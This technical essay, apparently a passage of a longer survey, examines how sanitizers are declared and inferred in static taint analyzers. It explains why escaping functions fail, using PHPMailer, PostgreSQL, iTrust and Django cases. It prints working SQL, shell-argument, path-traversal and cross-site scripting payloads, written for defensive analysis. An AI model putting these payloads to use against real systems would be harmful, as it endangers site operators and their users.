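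Semgrep applies a sanitizer only within the rule that declares it, but this helps only if the rule is narrow. Semgrep's sample rule has one sanitizer, `sanitize_input`, and two sinks, `html_output` and `eval`. If `sanitize_input` escaped HTML, it would protect the page but do very little for `eval`, which runs text as code. Semgrep would still treat the sanitized input as safe for both sinks.

A custom annotation can mark the wrong argument or output. In GitHub's example row, `Argument[*1]` refers to the buffer that receives MySQL's escaped text. A programmer who copies that row and changes only the function's name marks the second argument of `escape_sql`, the raw input, as sanitized. The escaped copy would still count as tainted, so the old alert would probably remain, while a later query that used the raw text might go unreported.

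In Laravel's query method `where`, the risk of SQL injection depends on which argument is tainted. Laravel inserts the column name directly into the SQL but sends the value separately, so the add-on treats a tainted column name as dangerous and removes SQL taint from the value. Its guide forbids the same escape on `whereRaw`, which puts its whole text into the query.

In Semgrep, a sanitizer pattern also covers everything inside the parentheses by default. Consider a program that looks up a name and escapes it for use in another query:

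```php
$name = escape_sql(fetch_name("SELECT name FROM users WHERE id = " . $id));
```

The inner query is open to injection, and the escaping happens only after the query has run. But because the query is inside the call to `escape_sql`, Semgrep treats `$id` as sanitized and doesn't report the vulnerability. Setting `exact: true` restores the alert.

An old way of declaring validators in Semgrep marked every use of a variable after the check as safe, even if the program had since assigned new untrusted data to it. Semgrep added the `by-side-effect` option partly to fix this. Snyk's sanitizer types allow a similar mistake. If a team registers a yes-or-no check as the type that makes its argument safe after any call, Snyk will treat the value as safe even if the program ignores the result of the check.

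A declaration can also be correct when it is written and become wrong when someone later edits the function. Suppose customers complain that their names appear with extra backslashes, and a programmer removes some of the escaping from `escape_sql`. The CodeQL row still matches the function's name, so the next scan's results don't change. Pysa would detect a renamed parameter but not this edit. Psalm's comment is directly above the code, where the person editing the function will see it, but a CodeQL row may be in another repository. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) describe a tool that compares models with code, and they point out that it has to check every model again each time the application changes.

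A patch can add a helper, call it, and declare it safe in the same change. This can be reasonable, since a new helper may well need a declaration. But the re-scan then uses rules that the patch itself changed. An `escape_sql` that copied its input unchanged would produce the same clean result, so in this case the re-scan is no evidence that the helper works.

### Suppressing one alert instead

The programmer could have dismissed the false alarm at A without annotating the helper, which would have left the alerts at B and C open. GitHub also keeps a record of the dismissal, whereas a barrier row makes all three alerts disappear as if someone had fixed the code.

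In Psalm, a reviewer who finds the suppression comment `@psalm-suppress TaintedInput` next to `WHERE id =` can see both the query and the decision to suppress its warning. With an escape annotation, the reviewer sees only a claim about the helper and has to search the program to find where the helper's output goes.

For one false alarm, suppressing that alert is safer than changing the model of a function used elsewhere. Suppression isn't always narrow, though, because Psalm users can also switch off a whole type of issue for a project. When a helper has two hundred correct callers, dismissing the alerts one at a time is tedious, and people probably stop reading them well before the end.

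### Why teams need annotations

According to Semgrep's *Taint mode is now in beta*, many of these false alarms arose because Semgrep then analyzed each function separately and assumed that taint could pass through all the others, including working sanitizers.

A tool with too many false alarms may never be used regularly. According to the post that introduced Psalm's taint analysis, the video company Vimeo once tried a commercial taint analyzer for PHP, and none of the issues it reported were exploitable. That gave Vimeo little reason to keep looking at the tool's reports. The post's author blamed many of the false alarms on the tool's poor understanding of types. When the author later tried Psalm's own analysis on Vimeo's code, it found many exploitable flaws.

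Mozilla's *Add sanitisation for taint data in the modelling file* records that in 2017 Mozilla added sanitizers to its configuration of Coverity, another commercial analyzer, to reduce false positives where the tool couldn't establish the integrity of data. Similarly, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.25.4 adds Swift 6.3.1 support, improvements to C# and Java* presents the new barrier rows as a way to suppress false positives without changing any queries.

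Declining to annotate also has a drawback. A Psalm user wrote on GitHub that upgrading the tool would produce dozens of false positives, and that adding escapes to remove them "could potentially mask actual taints down the road". The user's application stayed on version 5.15.0 instead, which avoided some bad annotations but meant going without whatever newer versions could detect.

### Inferring sanitizers automatically

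Writing these models by hand is slow, and researchers have tried to automate it since well before language models. *Merlin* (Livshits, Nori and colleagues, 2009) presents a tool that infers sources, sinks and sanitizers from the way data moves through a program. Any method that takes a string and returns a string is a candidate sanitizer. The tool relies on the assumption that most programs are mostly secure, so most paths from a source to a sink should pass through a sanitizer.

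Merlin turns this assumption into probabilities. For any three methods *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ that lie in that order on a path, it treats this combination as unlikely:

*m*₁ is a source, *m*₂ is not a sanitizer, and *m*₃ is a sink.

On its own, this rule would label too many methods as sanitizers, because every method between a source and a sink would qualify. Merlin therefore also treats two sanitizers on one path as unlikely. In an example from the paper, two paths each pass through a different method and then through a shared method, `Cleanse`. Labeling `Cleanse` as the sanitizer covers both paths with one label, so it is the natural choice.

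Livshits and colleagues ran Merlin on ten large web applications with CAT.NET, an analyzer whose standard configuration had only seven sanitizers. They confirmed 167 new specifications, which helped CAT.NET find 322 more vulnerabilities and removed 13 false positives, a 15% reduction. The 167 include sources and sinks as well as sanitizers, so the total doesn't measure how often Merlin was right about sanitizers. A low false-positive rate doesn't show this either, because a wrongly inferred sanitizer makes the analyzer miss real flaws.

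A more basic weakness for our purposes is that Merlin infers what a function does from where programmers put it. If every programmer at a company passes order numbers through `escape_sql` but leaves out the quotation marks around them in the query, the helper will sit on every path from source to sink. Merlin would then treat this widespread mistake as evidence that the helper is a sanitizer.

Seldon (2019) applied a similar idea to a large collection of programs. According to *InspectJS* (2021), which builds on it, Seldon draws a graph of the information flow, names each library function consistently across programs, and solves a linear optimization problem to give each function a confidence score as a source, a sink and a sanitizer. These scores also depend on how programs use a function, so a high sanitizer score for `escape_sql` wouldn't mean that its output was safe to use as an unquoted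 number in a query.

*LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes AdaTaint, a system in which a language model proposes sources and sinks from a project's functions, commit history and documentation. The system then tests the proposals against facts about the program. AdaTaint targets sources and sinks rather than sanitizers, so it doesn't establish how well a language model can recognize a working sanitizer.

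Kishor and colleagues at Amazon Web Services went further in checking the language model's work. Their model predicts which of a function's inputs can influence which outputs. An algorithm then lists every other flow that the function's inputs and outputs would allow, and tries to prove that each is impossible. In one example, a function takes a web request and a logger, and returns an error. The model predicts that data from the request can reach the logger. This prediction is complete only if no data can reach the returned error, which the algorithm can prove because the function returns either nothing or a fixed message. When such simple proofs aren't enough, the algorithm examines the functions that the original function calls.

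They tested 97 such models on six large Go codebases and proved them sound for 93% of the methods the models covered. The models added no false positives and let the analyzer finish nine checks that timed out without them. The proofs assume that the program has no data races and doesn't use reflection or unsafe memory operations.

That 93% isn't a precision for sanitizers, though, and this kind of proof couldn't validate our row. A correct `escape_sql` and a broken one both copy text from input to output with some changes. The flow from `in` to `out` is the same in each, so checking which flows exist can't tell them apart.

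*TaintRadar* (Rizk, Ben Hmida and Eshete, 2026) analyzes PHP code to work out which types of flaw each value is safe from, rather than treating a sanitizer as protection against all of them. It was right 83% of the time on NIST's collection of test programs, and it found 30 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 real applications, 27 of them SQL injections. Those figures measure the whole analyzer, not just its handling of sanitizers. The analyzer still starts from a list of functions for each type of flaw, with `mysql_escape_string` listed under SQL injection, so separating the types doesn't by itself distinguish a quoted value from a bare number.

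### Reviewing annotations

CodeQL's `provenance` column records how each row of a library model was produced. The values in GitHub's *Customizing library models for C#* include `manual`, `ai-manual` and `df-generated`, which separate handwritten rows from those that an AI model or a data flow tool helped to produce. A team could use the column to find every machine-proposed row and review those first. But whoever writes a row also fills in the column, so the value may be inaccurate, and a handwritten row can be just as wrong as a machine-proposed one.

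The Laravel add-on is stricter. Its guide tells authors to read a function's Laravel source before annotating it, and to prefer narrow kinds. Subclasses of an annotated custom validation class don't inherit the escape, so a reviewer can judge each class from its own code. In CodeQL, the user chooses whether subclasses are covered. A row with `subtypes` set to `True` also covers overriding methods, including any that do no escaping.

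The add-on's maintainers also keep vulnerable test programs that must continue to produce alerts. These tests caught a problem that would have been hard to see in review. To reduce false alarms, the maintainers tried an annotation that makes Psalm track each call to a function separately. With the annotation in place, alerts about HTML injection disappeared for several functions, including the database method `Connection::escape()`, although escaping text for SQL shouldn't affect them. The guide now requires authors to run the relevant test after adding this annotation, and to remove the annotation if the expected alert no longer appears.

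The shop could do the same for `escape_sql` by putting the four callers in a test file and requiring alerts for B, C and D. The proposed row would fail that test at B and C. The programmer would then have to handle the false alarm at A another way, such as by dismissing it or changing the query to a prepared statement.

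## Why a recognized sanitizer can be wrong for its sink

Callers A and B in the back-office program pass a value through the same sanitizing helper and send the result to the same database. Only B is open to attack, because A's query puts quotation marks around the value and B's doesn't. Whether a sanitizer works therefore depends on the query and where the value appears in it.

### The adequacy condition

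*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gave the first formal definition of a SQL injection attack. In its model, a program builds a query by joining constant strings with inputs that have each passed through a filter, the paper's word for a sanitizer. The database then parses the query into a *parse tree*, whose nodes are the nested parts of the text. A condition, for example, might consist of a column name, an equals sign and a number. In every legitimate query Su and Wassermann had seen, each input filled exactly one node of the tree, whereas an attack includes at least one input that doesn't fit any single node.

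We can turn this into a condition for one sanitizer at one position. Suppose a program puts the fixed text *p* before a value and the fixed text *s* after it. The sanitizer *f* is *adequate* for that position if:

*For every input x, the parser reads f(x) inside p + f(x) + s as one piece of data.*

"Data" here means a literal, such as a number or the contents of a quoted string. Su and Wassermann let the user of their method choose which nodes an input may fill, and in their tests they also permitted names and arithmetic. Those settings would be too loose for the order page. If a visitor sends `id` as the order number, the condition becomes `WHERE id = id`. The input fills a single node, a column name, but the query still returns everybody's orders.

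Adequacy is also stricter about queries that don't parse. Their definition doesn't count those as attacks, because the database would refuse to run them. But if the customer name O'Brien causes a syntax error, the parser isn't reading that name as data, and a name written by an attacker might do more than cause an error.

To test the definition, Su and Wassermann built SQLCHECK, which marks where each input begins and ends, parses the finished query, and blocks it if an input doesn't fill a permitted node in the parse tree. They installed it in the PHP and Java versions of five web applications. In each language it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests. The attack strings came from published advisories and similar lists, so they weren't designed to defeat this check.

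### Why a list of safe functions can't record it

The condition involves *f*, *p*, *s* and a parser, but a typical sanitizer model records only *f* and, through its kind, the language. The model is therefore correct only if *f* is adequate for every *p* and *s* that any program might use in that language. Converting a value to an integer comes close to meeting this requirement. Escaping functions generally don't, because their designers had one position in mind.

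To check the condition, an analyzer would have to recover the text around the value. *Preventing SQL Injection through Automatic Query Sanitization with ASSIST* (2010) describes a tool that does this to insert sanitizers automatically. The tool works out which queries can reach the database, with placeholders for the inputs, and parses them. It then looks up the type of the relevant column in the database schema to choose between a string sanitizer and a numeric one, because `WHERE id = ` doesn't show whether `id` holds numbers or text. The more recent TaintRadar, by Rizk and colleagues, also parses the schema and the SQL statements to assess whether a query is safe.

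### The input that breaks the order page

On the order page, *p* is `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ` and *s* is empty. The manual page from PHP lists the characters that `mysqli_real_escape_string` changes: the NUL character, newline, carriage return, backslash, single quote, double quote and Ctrl+Z. The input `0 OR 1=1` contains none of them, so it comes out exactly as it went in:

```
parameter        0 OR 1=1
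after escaping   0 OR 1=1
query            SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 0 OR 1=1
```

The parse trees show what went wrong:

```
id = 17                     id = 0 OR 1=1

condition                   condition
├─ id                       ├─ condition
├─ =                        │  ├─ id
└─ 17      from visitor     │  ├─ =
                            │  └─ 0     from visitor
                            ├─ OR       from visitor
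                            └─ 1=1      from visitor
```

No node in the tree on the right contains exactly `0 OR 1=1`. The condition is true for every row, as it is with `17 OR 1=1`.

Twenty years ago, Su and Wassermann described a mistake very similar to the one on the order page. In their example, an online store looks up a customer's saved credit cards and doubles each single quote in the input. The card type is a number, so the programmer put no quotation marks around it in the query. A visitor who sends `2 OR 1=1`, which contains no quotes to double, gets all the card numbers in the database.

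The same function has different results in other positions:

| Position | Input | Part of the query after escaping | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bare number | `0 OR 1=1` | `WHERE id = 0 OR 1=1` | no |
| in single quotes | `' OR 1=1 -- ` | `WHERE name = '\' OR 1=1 -- '` | yes |
| in double quotes, with backslash escapes off | `" OR 1=1 -- ` | `WHERE name = "" OR 1=1 -- "` | no |
| column to sort by | `total DESC` | `ORDER BY total DESC` | no |

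In the second row, the backslash makes the visitor's quotation mark part of the string, so the whole input is one piece of data. The third row depends on the database setting `NO_BACKSLASH_ESCAPES`. When it is on, the function escapes only single quotes, so a double quote in the input can end the string. An analyzer that distinguishes quoted values from unquoted ones, as Psalm does, would presumably still accept this query. The setting may not appear in the program's source code.

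*New function mysqli_quote_string*, a proposal for PHP 8.6, notes that `real_escape_string` has no valid use outside quotation marks. According to the proposal, the function's long name and the need to add the quotation marks by hand make it very easy to introduce a serious vulnerability by accident. PHP's developers accepted the proposal by 15 votes to 2. The new function escapes the value and adds the single quotes itself, which moves the quotation marks from *p* and *s* into *f*. On the order page, it would produce `WHERE id = '0 OR 1=1'`, and MySQL would compare `id` with one harmless string.

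The proposal also describes a risk in switching to the new function. Programmers have to delete the quotation marks they used to write by hand, and anyone who does this but forgets to change the function name will recreate the vulnerability in the order page.

### Escaping for the wrong language or position

The order page escapes for the right language in the wrong position. A program can also escape for the wrong language, particularly where one language sits inside another. *Using Unit Testing to Detect Sanitization Flaws* (2018) reports a previously unknown vulnerability of this kind in iTrust, an open source medical application. In simplified form, iTrust put a request parameter into a button like this:

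```html
<input type="button"
       onclick="parent.location.href='getPatientID.jsp?forward=VALUE';">
```

The programmer had passed the value through `escapeHtml`, and the value does end up in HTML. But it's also inside a JavaScript string. A browser decodes the HTML in the attribute first and then runs the result as a script. If the attacker sends `'; alert(1); //`, the browser runs this:

```javascript
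parent.location.href='getPatientID.jsp?forward='; alert(1); //';
```

Encoding the single quote for HTML wouldn't help, because the browser would decode it before running the script. The value needs to be escaped for JavaScript first and then for HTML. The paper also gives an example that applies both in the opposite order and remains vulnerable. An analyzer that lists `escapeHtml` as a sanitizer for cross-site scripting would report nothing in either case.

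Some inner languages are very small. In SQL, the `LIKE` operator compares text with a pattern in which `%` matches anything and `_` matches any one character. As a reader's note on the manual page of PHP points out, `mysqli_real_escape_string` leaves both unchanged. Suppose the shop checks a discount code like this:

```
input    %
query    SELECT * FROM vouchers WHERE code LIKE '%'
```

The sanitizer is adequate for SQL parsing because the parser reads the input as one string. But `LIKE` then interprets that string as a pattern that matches every voucher, so the visitor gets a discount. Whether to call this injection is partly a matter of taste.

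### Replacing too little

Handwritten sanitizers often delete dangerous text. In JavaScript, `replace` changes only the first occurrence if its first argument is a plain string:

```
code      path.replace("../", "")
input     ../../etc/passwd
output    ../etc/passwd
```

A global replacement deals with every occurrence, but it makes a single pass through the text:

```
code      path.replace(/\.\.\//g, "")
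input     ....//....//etc/passwd
output    ../../etc/passwd
```

The function removes the `../` in the middle of `....//`. The characters on either side then form a new `../`, which the function has already passed. Repeating the replacement until nothing changes would fix this, but rejecting any path that contains `..` would be simpler.

A rule that accepts only global replacements, like CodeQL's for cross-site scripting in JavaScript, excludes the first of these mistakes but not the second.

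### A quoted argument that a program reads as an option

Caller D in the back-office program searches the order log with `grep`. Suppose the programmer repairs it by quoting the word properly for the shell, so that a semicolon or a space in the word can't start a new command. An attacker can still do this:

```
input      -vezzz
command    grep '-vezzz' orders.log
```

The quoting works, and the shell passes `-vezzz` to `grep` as a single argument. But `grep` treats an argument that begins with a hyphen as options. Here `-v` selects the lines that don't match and `-e zzz` sets the text to match, so the command prints every line without `zzz`, which is probably the entire log. This is called *argument injection*, and the usual remedy is to write `grep -- '-vezzz' orders.log`, where `--` marks the end of the options.

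This problem can occur without a shell. The C coding standard from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) describes a flaw in the Solaris remote login service, which started the `login` program directly and passed it an externally supplied user name. An attacker could choose a name that `login` would read as an option and gain unauthorized access. The fix was again to put `--` before the name.

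An analyzer that treats shell quoting as a barrier for command injection would report neither version of the `grep` command. Quoting does prevent the attacker from starting a second command, but the entry in the analyzer's sanitizer list doesn't cover what `grep` does with its arguments.

### Changing the value after sanitizing it

A sanitizer's output is safe only while it stays as it is. Suppose a program escapes a name, decodes it as part of a web address, and then puts it inside quotation marks:

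```
input            %27 OR 1=1 --
after escaping   %27 OR 1=1 --
after decoding   ' OR 1=1 --
```

`%27` is the URL encoding of a single quote. The escaping function leaves it unchanged because it contains no literal quote, and the decoding step then turns it into an unescaped quote. Decoding before escaping would solve the problem.

Shortening a value can do similar damage. Here a program escapes a name and a city, cuts the name to ten characters so that it fits a database column, and joins both into a query:

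```
name             abcdefghi'
after escaping   abcdefghi\'
after cutting    abcdefghi\
city             OR 1=1 --
query            ... WHERE name = 'abcdefghi\' AND city = ' OR 1=1 -- '
```

Truncating the escaped name removes the quotation mark but leaves the backslash, which then escapes the name's closing quotation mark. The string therefore continues to the next quotation mark, and the database parses the city as SQL, even though both values went through the right function for their position.

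In both examples, the taint search has already stopped at the escaping call, so the analyzer never considers the decoding or the cutting.

Databases also undo escaping, as they should. If a program escapes `O'Brien` when it saves a new customer, the database stores the name without the backslash. When another part of the program later builds a query from the stored name, the quotation mark is dangerous again. Su and Wassermann mention these *second-order* attacks as one way around quote escaping. To catch them, an analyzer has to connect the place where a program saves a value to the places where it reads it back. TaintRadar adds such links to its graph.

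### Two escapings that undo each other

Escaping a value twice can undo the protection, as it did in PHPMailer, a popular PHP library for sending email.

By default, PHPMailer sends messages through PHP's `mail` function. It used the function's fifth parameter, which holds extra options for the server's mail program, to pass the sender's address after `-f`. In December 2016, Dawid Golunski reported that an address could satisfy PHPMailer's checks and still contain more options, which an attacker could use to run code on the server (CVE-2016-10033). According to PHPMailer's *About the CVE 2016 10033 and CVE 2016 10045 vulnerabilities*, a site was at risk if it used `mail`, took the From address from user input, set no separate sender, and didn't run the mail server Postfix. Many contact forms use the visitor's address as the From address so that the site's owner can press "reply".

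Version 5.2.18 fixed the problem by quoting the address for the shell:

```php
$params = sprintf('-f%s', escapeshellarg($this->Sender));
```

`escapeshellarg` turns a string into a single shell argument by putting single quotes around it and replacing each single quote inside it with `'\''`, which closes the quotation, adds a literal single quote and reopens the quotation. This is a reasonable function for the job, but `mail` also applies `escapeshellcmd` to the same parameter before running the command. `escapeshellcmd` puts a backslash before special characters, including the backslash itself.

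Solar Designer (2016), in *PHPMailer < 5.2.18 Remote Code Execution*, questioned the fix on a public mailing list and tried the combination on a harmless address:

```
address                "from ' -Xstuff"@host.tld
after escapeshellarg   '"from '\'' -Xstuff"@host.tld'
after escapeshellcmd   '\"from '\\'' -Xstuff\"@host.tld\'
```

In the second line, the shell would read `\'` as a literal quotation mark, and the space before `-Xstuff` is inside quotation marks. In the third line, `\\` is a literal backslash and the two quotation marks after it enclose nothing, so the space is outside quotation marks and separates two arguments. Solar Designer traced the running program and found that the mail program had received `-Xstuff"@host.tld'` as a separate argument.

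Golunski had found the same problem, which became CVE-2016-10045, and an exploit appeared on a public mailing list the same day. According to PHPMailer's advisory, an incorrect fix for the first vulnerability caused the second.

In the adequacy condition's terms, the programmers considered *p* + *f*(*x*) + *s*, but the shell received *p* + *g*(*f*(*x*)) + *s*, where *f* is `escapeshellarg` and *g* is `escapeshellcmd`. Buonopane, who also wrote the second patch, explains in an advisory that `escapeshellcmd` cancels any guarantee that `escapeshellarg` gave. In version 5.2.20, released on December 28, PHPMailer stopped relying on escaping and severely restricted which sender addresses it would pass to `mail`. The restriction excludes some unusual addresses that the email standards allow. PHPMailer also recommends avoiding `mail` and sending messages to the local mail server over SMTP, which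 doesn't involve a shell.

An analyzer that treats the fifth parameter of `mail` as a sink and `escapeshellarg` as a sanitizer for shell commands would have raised an alert on the original code. On version 5.2.18, it would have stopped its search at `escapeshellarg` and reported nothing, although an attacker could still add options. Following the data further through PHPMailer's source wouldn't have helped, because the second escaping happens inside PHP.

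The analyzer might then have raised an alert on 5.2.20, the version with the better fix. A check written for one library isn't on any analyzer's built-in list of validators, so the analyzer would still have treated the data as tainted after the check.

### Mismatched character encodings

A sanitizer works on characters, but a computer stores bytes, and different encodings group the same bytes into different characters. In this example, the escaping function assumes that each byte is one character, while the database uses GBK, an encoding for Chinese:

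```
input bytes           BF 27       27 is a single quote
after escaping        BF 5C 27    5C is the added backslash
as the database       BF 5C       one Chinese character
  reads them          27          a single quote
```

According to the PHP manual, `mysqli_real_escape_string` follows the connection's character set only if the programmer sets it on the server or through `mysqli_set_charset`. If a program changes the encoding with an ordinary SQL command instead, the function may escape input for a different character set from the one the database uses. The database can then read the added backslash as the second half of a character, which leaves the quotation mark free to end the string.

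### A flaw in PostgreSQL's own escaping functions

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, provides official functions for escaping text. On February 13, 2025, the project announced that four of them were faulty. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) rates the vulnerability 8.1 out of 10 and lists versions 13 to 17 as affected if they lack the new update.

Stephen Fewer of the security company Rapid7 (2025) discovered this vulnerability while studying another one in BeyondTrust's remote support product. Press reports had linked that other vulnerability to a break-in at the US Treasury. The product used a short PHP script to make a session key safe to use in a query. The script called `pg_escape_string`, which relies on one of the four PostgreSQL escaping functions, and put single quotes around the result. Another script inserted the quoted key into a query and sent it to `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line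 program.

The escaping function mishandled characters that take up several bytes. In UTF-8, the most common encoding, the first byte of a character indicates how many bytes the character has. The function copied that many bytes without checking that they formed a valid character. If an attacker sent the first byte of a two-byte character followed by a single quote, the function copied the pair as one character and didn't escape the quote.

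A PostgreSQL server would have rejected the invalid text. PostgreSQL's *Release 17.3* (2025) states that there is no danger when a program sends the escaped string directly to the server. But `psql` reads its input before the server does, and it took the stray byte as the end of the string, so whatever followed became a new statement. `psql` also has its own commands, including one that runs shell commands, so the attacker could take over the machine. The two cases had the same values of *f*, *p* and *s* but different parsers.

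The attacker also needed a way to get the invalid byte into the session key. A shell script in BeyondTrust's product passed the key to `echo` without quoting the variable. If the key began with a certain option, `echo` converted codes in the rest of the text into arbitrary bytes. This was another argument injection vulnerability, the one BeyondTrust had patched in December 2024. Rapid7 later found a route that didn't need it.

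BeyondTrust's patch added the missing quotation marks and a check that a normal key consists of exactly 32 letters and digits. Letters and digits need no escaping, so a flaw in the escaping function can't make a key that passes this check dangerous. Rapid7 confirmed that the patch blocked both vulnerabilities, even though the fault in PostgreSQL remained for another two months.

PostgreSQL's developers needed more than one attempt to repair its escaping functions. The functions now check the encoding of the whole input, but the project warns that this works only if the function, the server and any program in between agree on the encoding. A week later, PostgreSQL's *Release 14.17* (2025) corrected "one serious oversight" in the changes, which had made two of the functions ignore the length that the caller specified, so they could include unwanted text. The developers also changed how the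 functions handle invalid bytes. Misch explained to the other developers in *Decision by Monday* that the first version of the fix removed the byte after an invalid one as well. That made no difference if a program simply put the result in a query, but it could matter if the program processed the escaped text further. PHP's PostgreSQL extensions also needed a correction because, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-1735*, they didn't check whether the escaping functions had reported an error, which could crash the program.

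CVE-2025-1094 probably endangered few other programs, since most send their queries straight to the server. Solar Designer (2025), in *CVE-2025-1094*, quotes Rapid7's Caitlin Condon, who called the flaw hard to exploit and didn't expect to see attacks on PostgreSQL more broadly.

An analyzer that lists `pg_escape_string` as a SQL sanitizer would have reported no SQL injection in BeyondTrust's scripts, even if it had followed the key from one script to the other. A stricter analyzer that also checked for quotation marks around the value would have found them and reported no injection either. Unlike the order page, the scripts used the official function in the position it was made for. The analyzer's report would also have been the same before and after February 13, because the fix changed PostgreSQL's library, not the scripts.

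## How often sanitizers and fixes written by people fail

PHPMailer and iTrust both had sanitizers that failed, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate how common such failures are. That requires collecting sanitizers without knowing in advance which ones are broken, then testing each one where the program uses it. Researchers have done this for websites and open source applications, but their data date from 2021 or earlier, so the results are historical.

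### Hand-written sanitizers on popular websites

*Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* (Klein, Barber and colleagues, 2022) studied cross-site scripting in code that runs in the browser, where a script reads part of the page's address and writes it into the page. The address is a source because an attacker can put anything in a link. The sinks include `document.write` and `innerHTML`, which turn text into HTML. No major browser had a built-in function for cleaning HTML at the time, so many programmers wrote their own.

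The study had six steps:

1. A modified version of Firefox visited the 20,000 most popular websites in April and May 2021, along with a random sample of links from each. It recorded every string operation on data that traveled from a source to a sink.
2. For flows from the address to a dangerous sink, the researchers generated an attack to suit the position where the data landed, and visited the page again with the attack in the address. Some sanitizers act only when they find a dangerous character, and this made them run.
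3. The researchers kept the flows in which some operation dealt with dangerous characters, and counted identical sequences of operations as one sanitizer.
4. A program called SemAttack calculated the set of all strings that each sanitizer could output, and checked whether any of them contained a working attack.
5. If so, SemAttack worked backward through the operations to find an input that would produce the attack.
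6. The browser opened the page with that input, and the researchers counted a success only if the script ran.

Take a sanitizer that consists of `value.replace('"', '')`, on a page that puts the value inside a double-quoted attribute. The sanitizer deletes only the first double quote, so its output can still contain an attack. Working backward, SemAttack finds that the input needs one extra quote at the front:

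```
wanted output    " onload=alert(1) foo="
needed input     "" onload=alert(1) foo="
```

SemAttack comes close to checking the adequacy condition because it covers every possible output of the sanitizer. But it compares those outputs with a small number of attack strings and doesn't check how a browser would parse each output. A sanitizer that passes could still fail against an attack outside that set.

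The researchers found 817 distinct sanitizers and could analyze 705 of them, which came from 1,415 domains. SemAttack classified 88 of the 705 (12.5%) as insecure where the site used them. The researchers could test 78 of those on the live sites and made a script run for 40 (51.3%), so just under 6% of the 705 had a confirmed exploit. Of the other 38 attempts, 20 failed because the page cut the attack out of the address in a way that SemAttack hadn't modeled, and five because the text landed in a type of script block that browsers don't execute.

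Counting domains gives a lower figure. About 7% of the domains with a sanitizer had an insecure one, partly because each insecure sanitizer appeared on an average of 1.04 domains, compared with 1.93 for sanitizers in general. Of the sites that hosted a sanitizer themselves, 9.9% had an insecure one, compared with 4.7% of those that loaded one from another domain. Klein and colleagues take this as evidence that website programmers write most of the insecure sanitizers and that well-tested libraries contribute fewer.

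Missing sanitizers were more common than broken ones. Another 2,372 domains had dangerous flows with no sanitizer, a case that ordinary taint analysis is good at finding.

The researchers switched off a browser defense that encodes certain characters in an address before a script can read them, because they wanted to study deliberate sanitization and some older browsers lacked this defense. Some of the 40 exploits might therefore have failed in an ordinary browser of the time. The researchers also didn't log in to any site during the crawl, and they left validators out of the study.

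Klein and colleagues also cite a 2021 Google report that attributed more than half of the root causes of this kind of flaw to bugs in HTML sanitizers. This is compatible with a failure rate of 12.5% because the two figures have different denominators. If programmers sanitize nearly everything, most of the remaining flaws will involve a bad sanitizer, even if bad sanitizers are rare. We should expect something similar in a project that has closed all its taint alerts. Its remaining injection flaws are ones the analyzer doesn't detect, and faulty sanitizers are an obvious place to look for them.

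### Sanitizers that work in only one position

Many of the sanitizers that passed would fail after a small edit to the page. The paper illustrates this with `encodeURI` and two lines that differ only in their quotation marks:

```javascript
document.write('<img src="https://ad.com/?referrer=' + encodeURI(ref) + '">');  // safe
document.write("<img src='https://ad.com/?referrer=" + encodeURI(ref) + "'>");  // vulnerable
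```

As in the earlier link example, `encodeURI` doesn't protect a value in single quotes. It encodes the spaces an attacker would normally need between attributes, but browsers also accept a slash there. The input `'/onload='alert(1)'/foo='` therefore closes the address on the second line and adds a script that runs when the image loads. A programmer could create this flaw by tidying up the quotation marks on the first line, without touching the sanitizer.

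To see how widespread the problem was, Klein and colleagues compared the characters that each sanitizer handled with the characters that OWASP recommends encoding in that context:

| Where the value lands | Sanitizers | Handle every recommended character |
|---|---|---|
| HTML outside attributes | 169 | 78 (46%) |
| HTML attribute | 480 | 87 (18%) |
| JavaScript | 55 | 4 (7%) |

About three quarters of the sanitizers fall short of the OWASP recommendation. Klein and colleagues conclude that most aren't general enough to prevent cross-site scripting in a slightly different context, but they didn't test this by moving each sanitizer to a new position and attacking it. They also call the OWASP list rather aggressive, so a sanitizer can miss a character on it and still be safe in several places. The figures for quotation marks are easier to interpret. Of the sanitizers for attributes, 79% handled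 double quotes but only 60% handled single quotes.

One of the insecure sanitizers looked roughly like this:

```javascript
function sanitize(v) {
  return v.replace(/</g, "&lt;").replace(/>/g, "&gt;");
}
document.write('<iframe src="http://example.org;cat=' + sanitize(cat) + '?"></iframe>');
```

The function stops an attacker from opening a new tag, but it doesn't change double quotes, and the value is inside a double-quoted attribute. An attacker can therefore close the attribute and add an `onload` script to the frame. CodeQL's JavaScript rule for replacements would accept the first of the two as a barrier. The study didn't count how many of the 88 insecure sanitizers a static analyzer would recognize, so 12.5% isn't the rate at which analyzers miss flaws.

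### Eight Django applications

In *DjangoChecker*, Steinhauser and Tůma (2019) came closer to measuring what analyzers miss. They studied web applications built with Django, a Python framework that escapes values for HTML by default when inserting them into a page. This escaping is wrong in some positions, such as inside a script.

The DjangoChecker tool follows data while the application runs. It tracks each value through any sanitizers to the finished page, recording which sanitizers processed the value and in what order. It places a random marker next to the value, parses the page roughly as a browser would, and looks for the marker. The marker's location reveals the sequence of contexts around the value, such as a JavaScript string inside an HTML page.

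The tool then consults a handwritten table of what each sanitizer can handle. Let *M*(*s*) be the set of context sequences that sanitizer *s* handles correctly. If a value has passed through *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, the sanitization is sufficient for a context sequence *C* if:

*C* ∈ *M*(*s*₁) × *M*(*s*₂) × … × *M*(*s*ₙ)

In other words, *C* must divide into consecutive pieces, with each sanitizer handling its own piece.

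Steinhauser and Tůma ran the tool on eight mature open source applications and found incorrect sanitizations in all but one. The error rate ranged from 0% to 21% per application, and in total 85 of 661 sanitizations were incorrect. In seven of the 85 cases the program used no sanitizer, and in the other 78 it used one that didn't suit the context.

Here is one of the 78, from an application called Ralph:

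```html
<input type="hidden" name="answer" value={{answer}} />
```

Django replaces the part in double braces with the escaped value of `answer`. The template has no quotation marks around this value, so a space ends it. An attacker who stores `xxx accesskey=X onclick=alert(1)` therefore adds two attributes to the field. The field is invisible, so nobody can click on it, but the script runs if the victim presses the keyboard shortcut set by `accesskey`.

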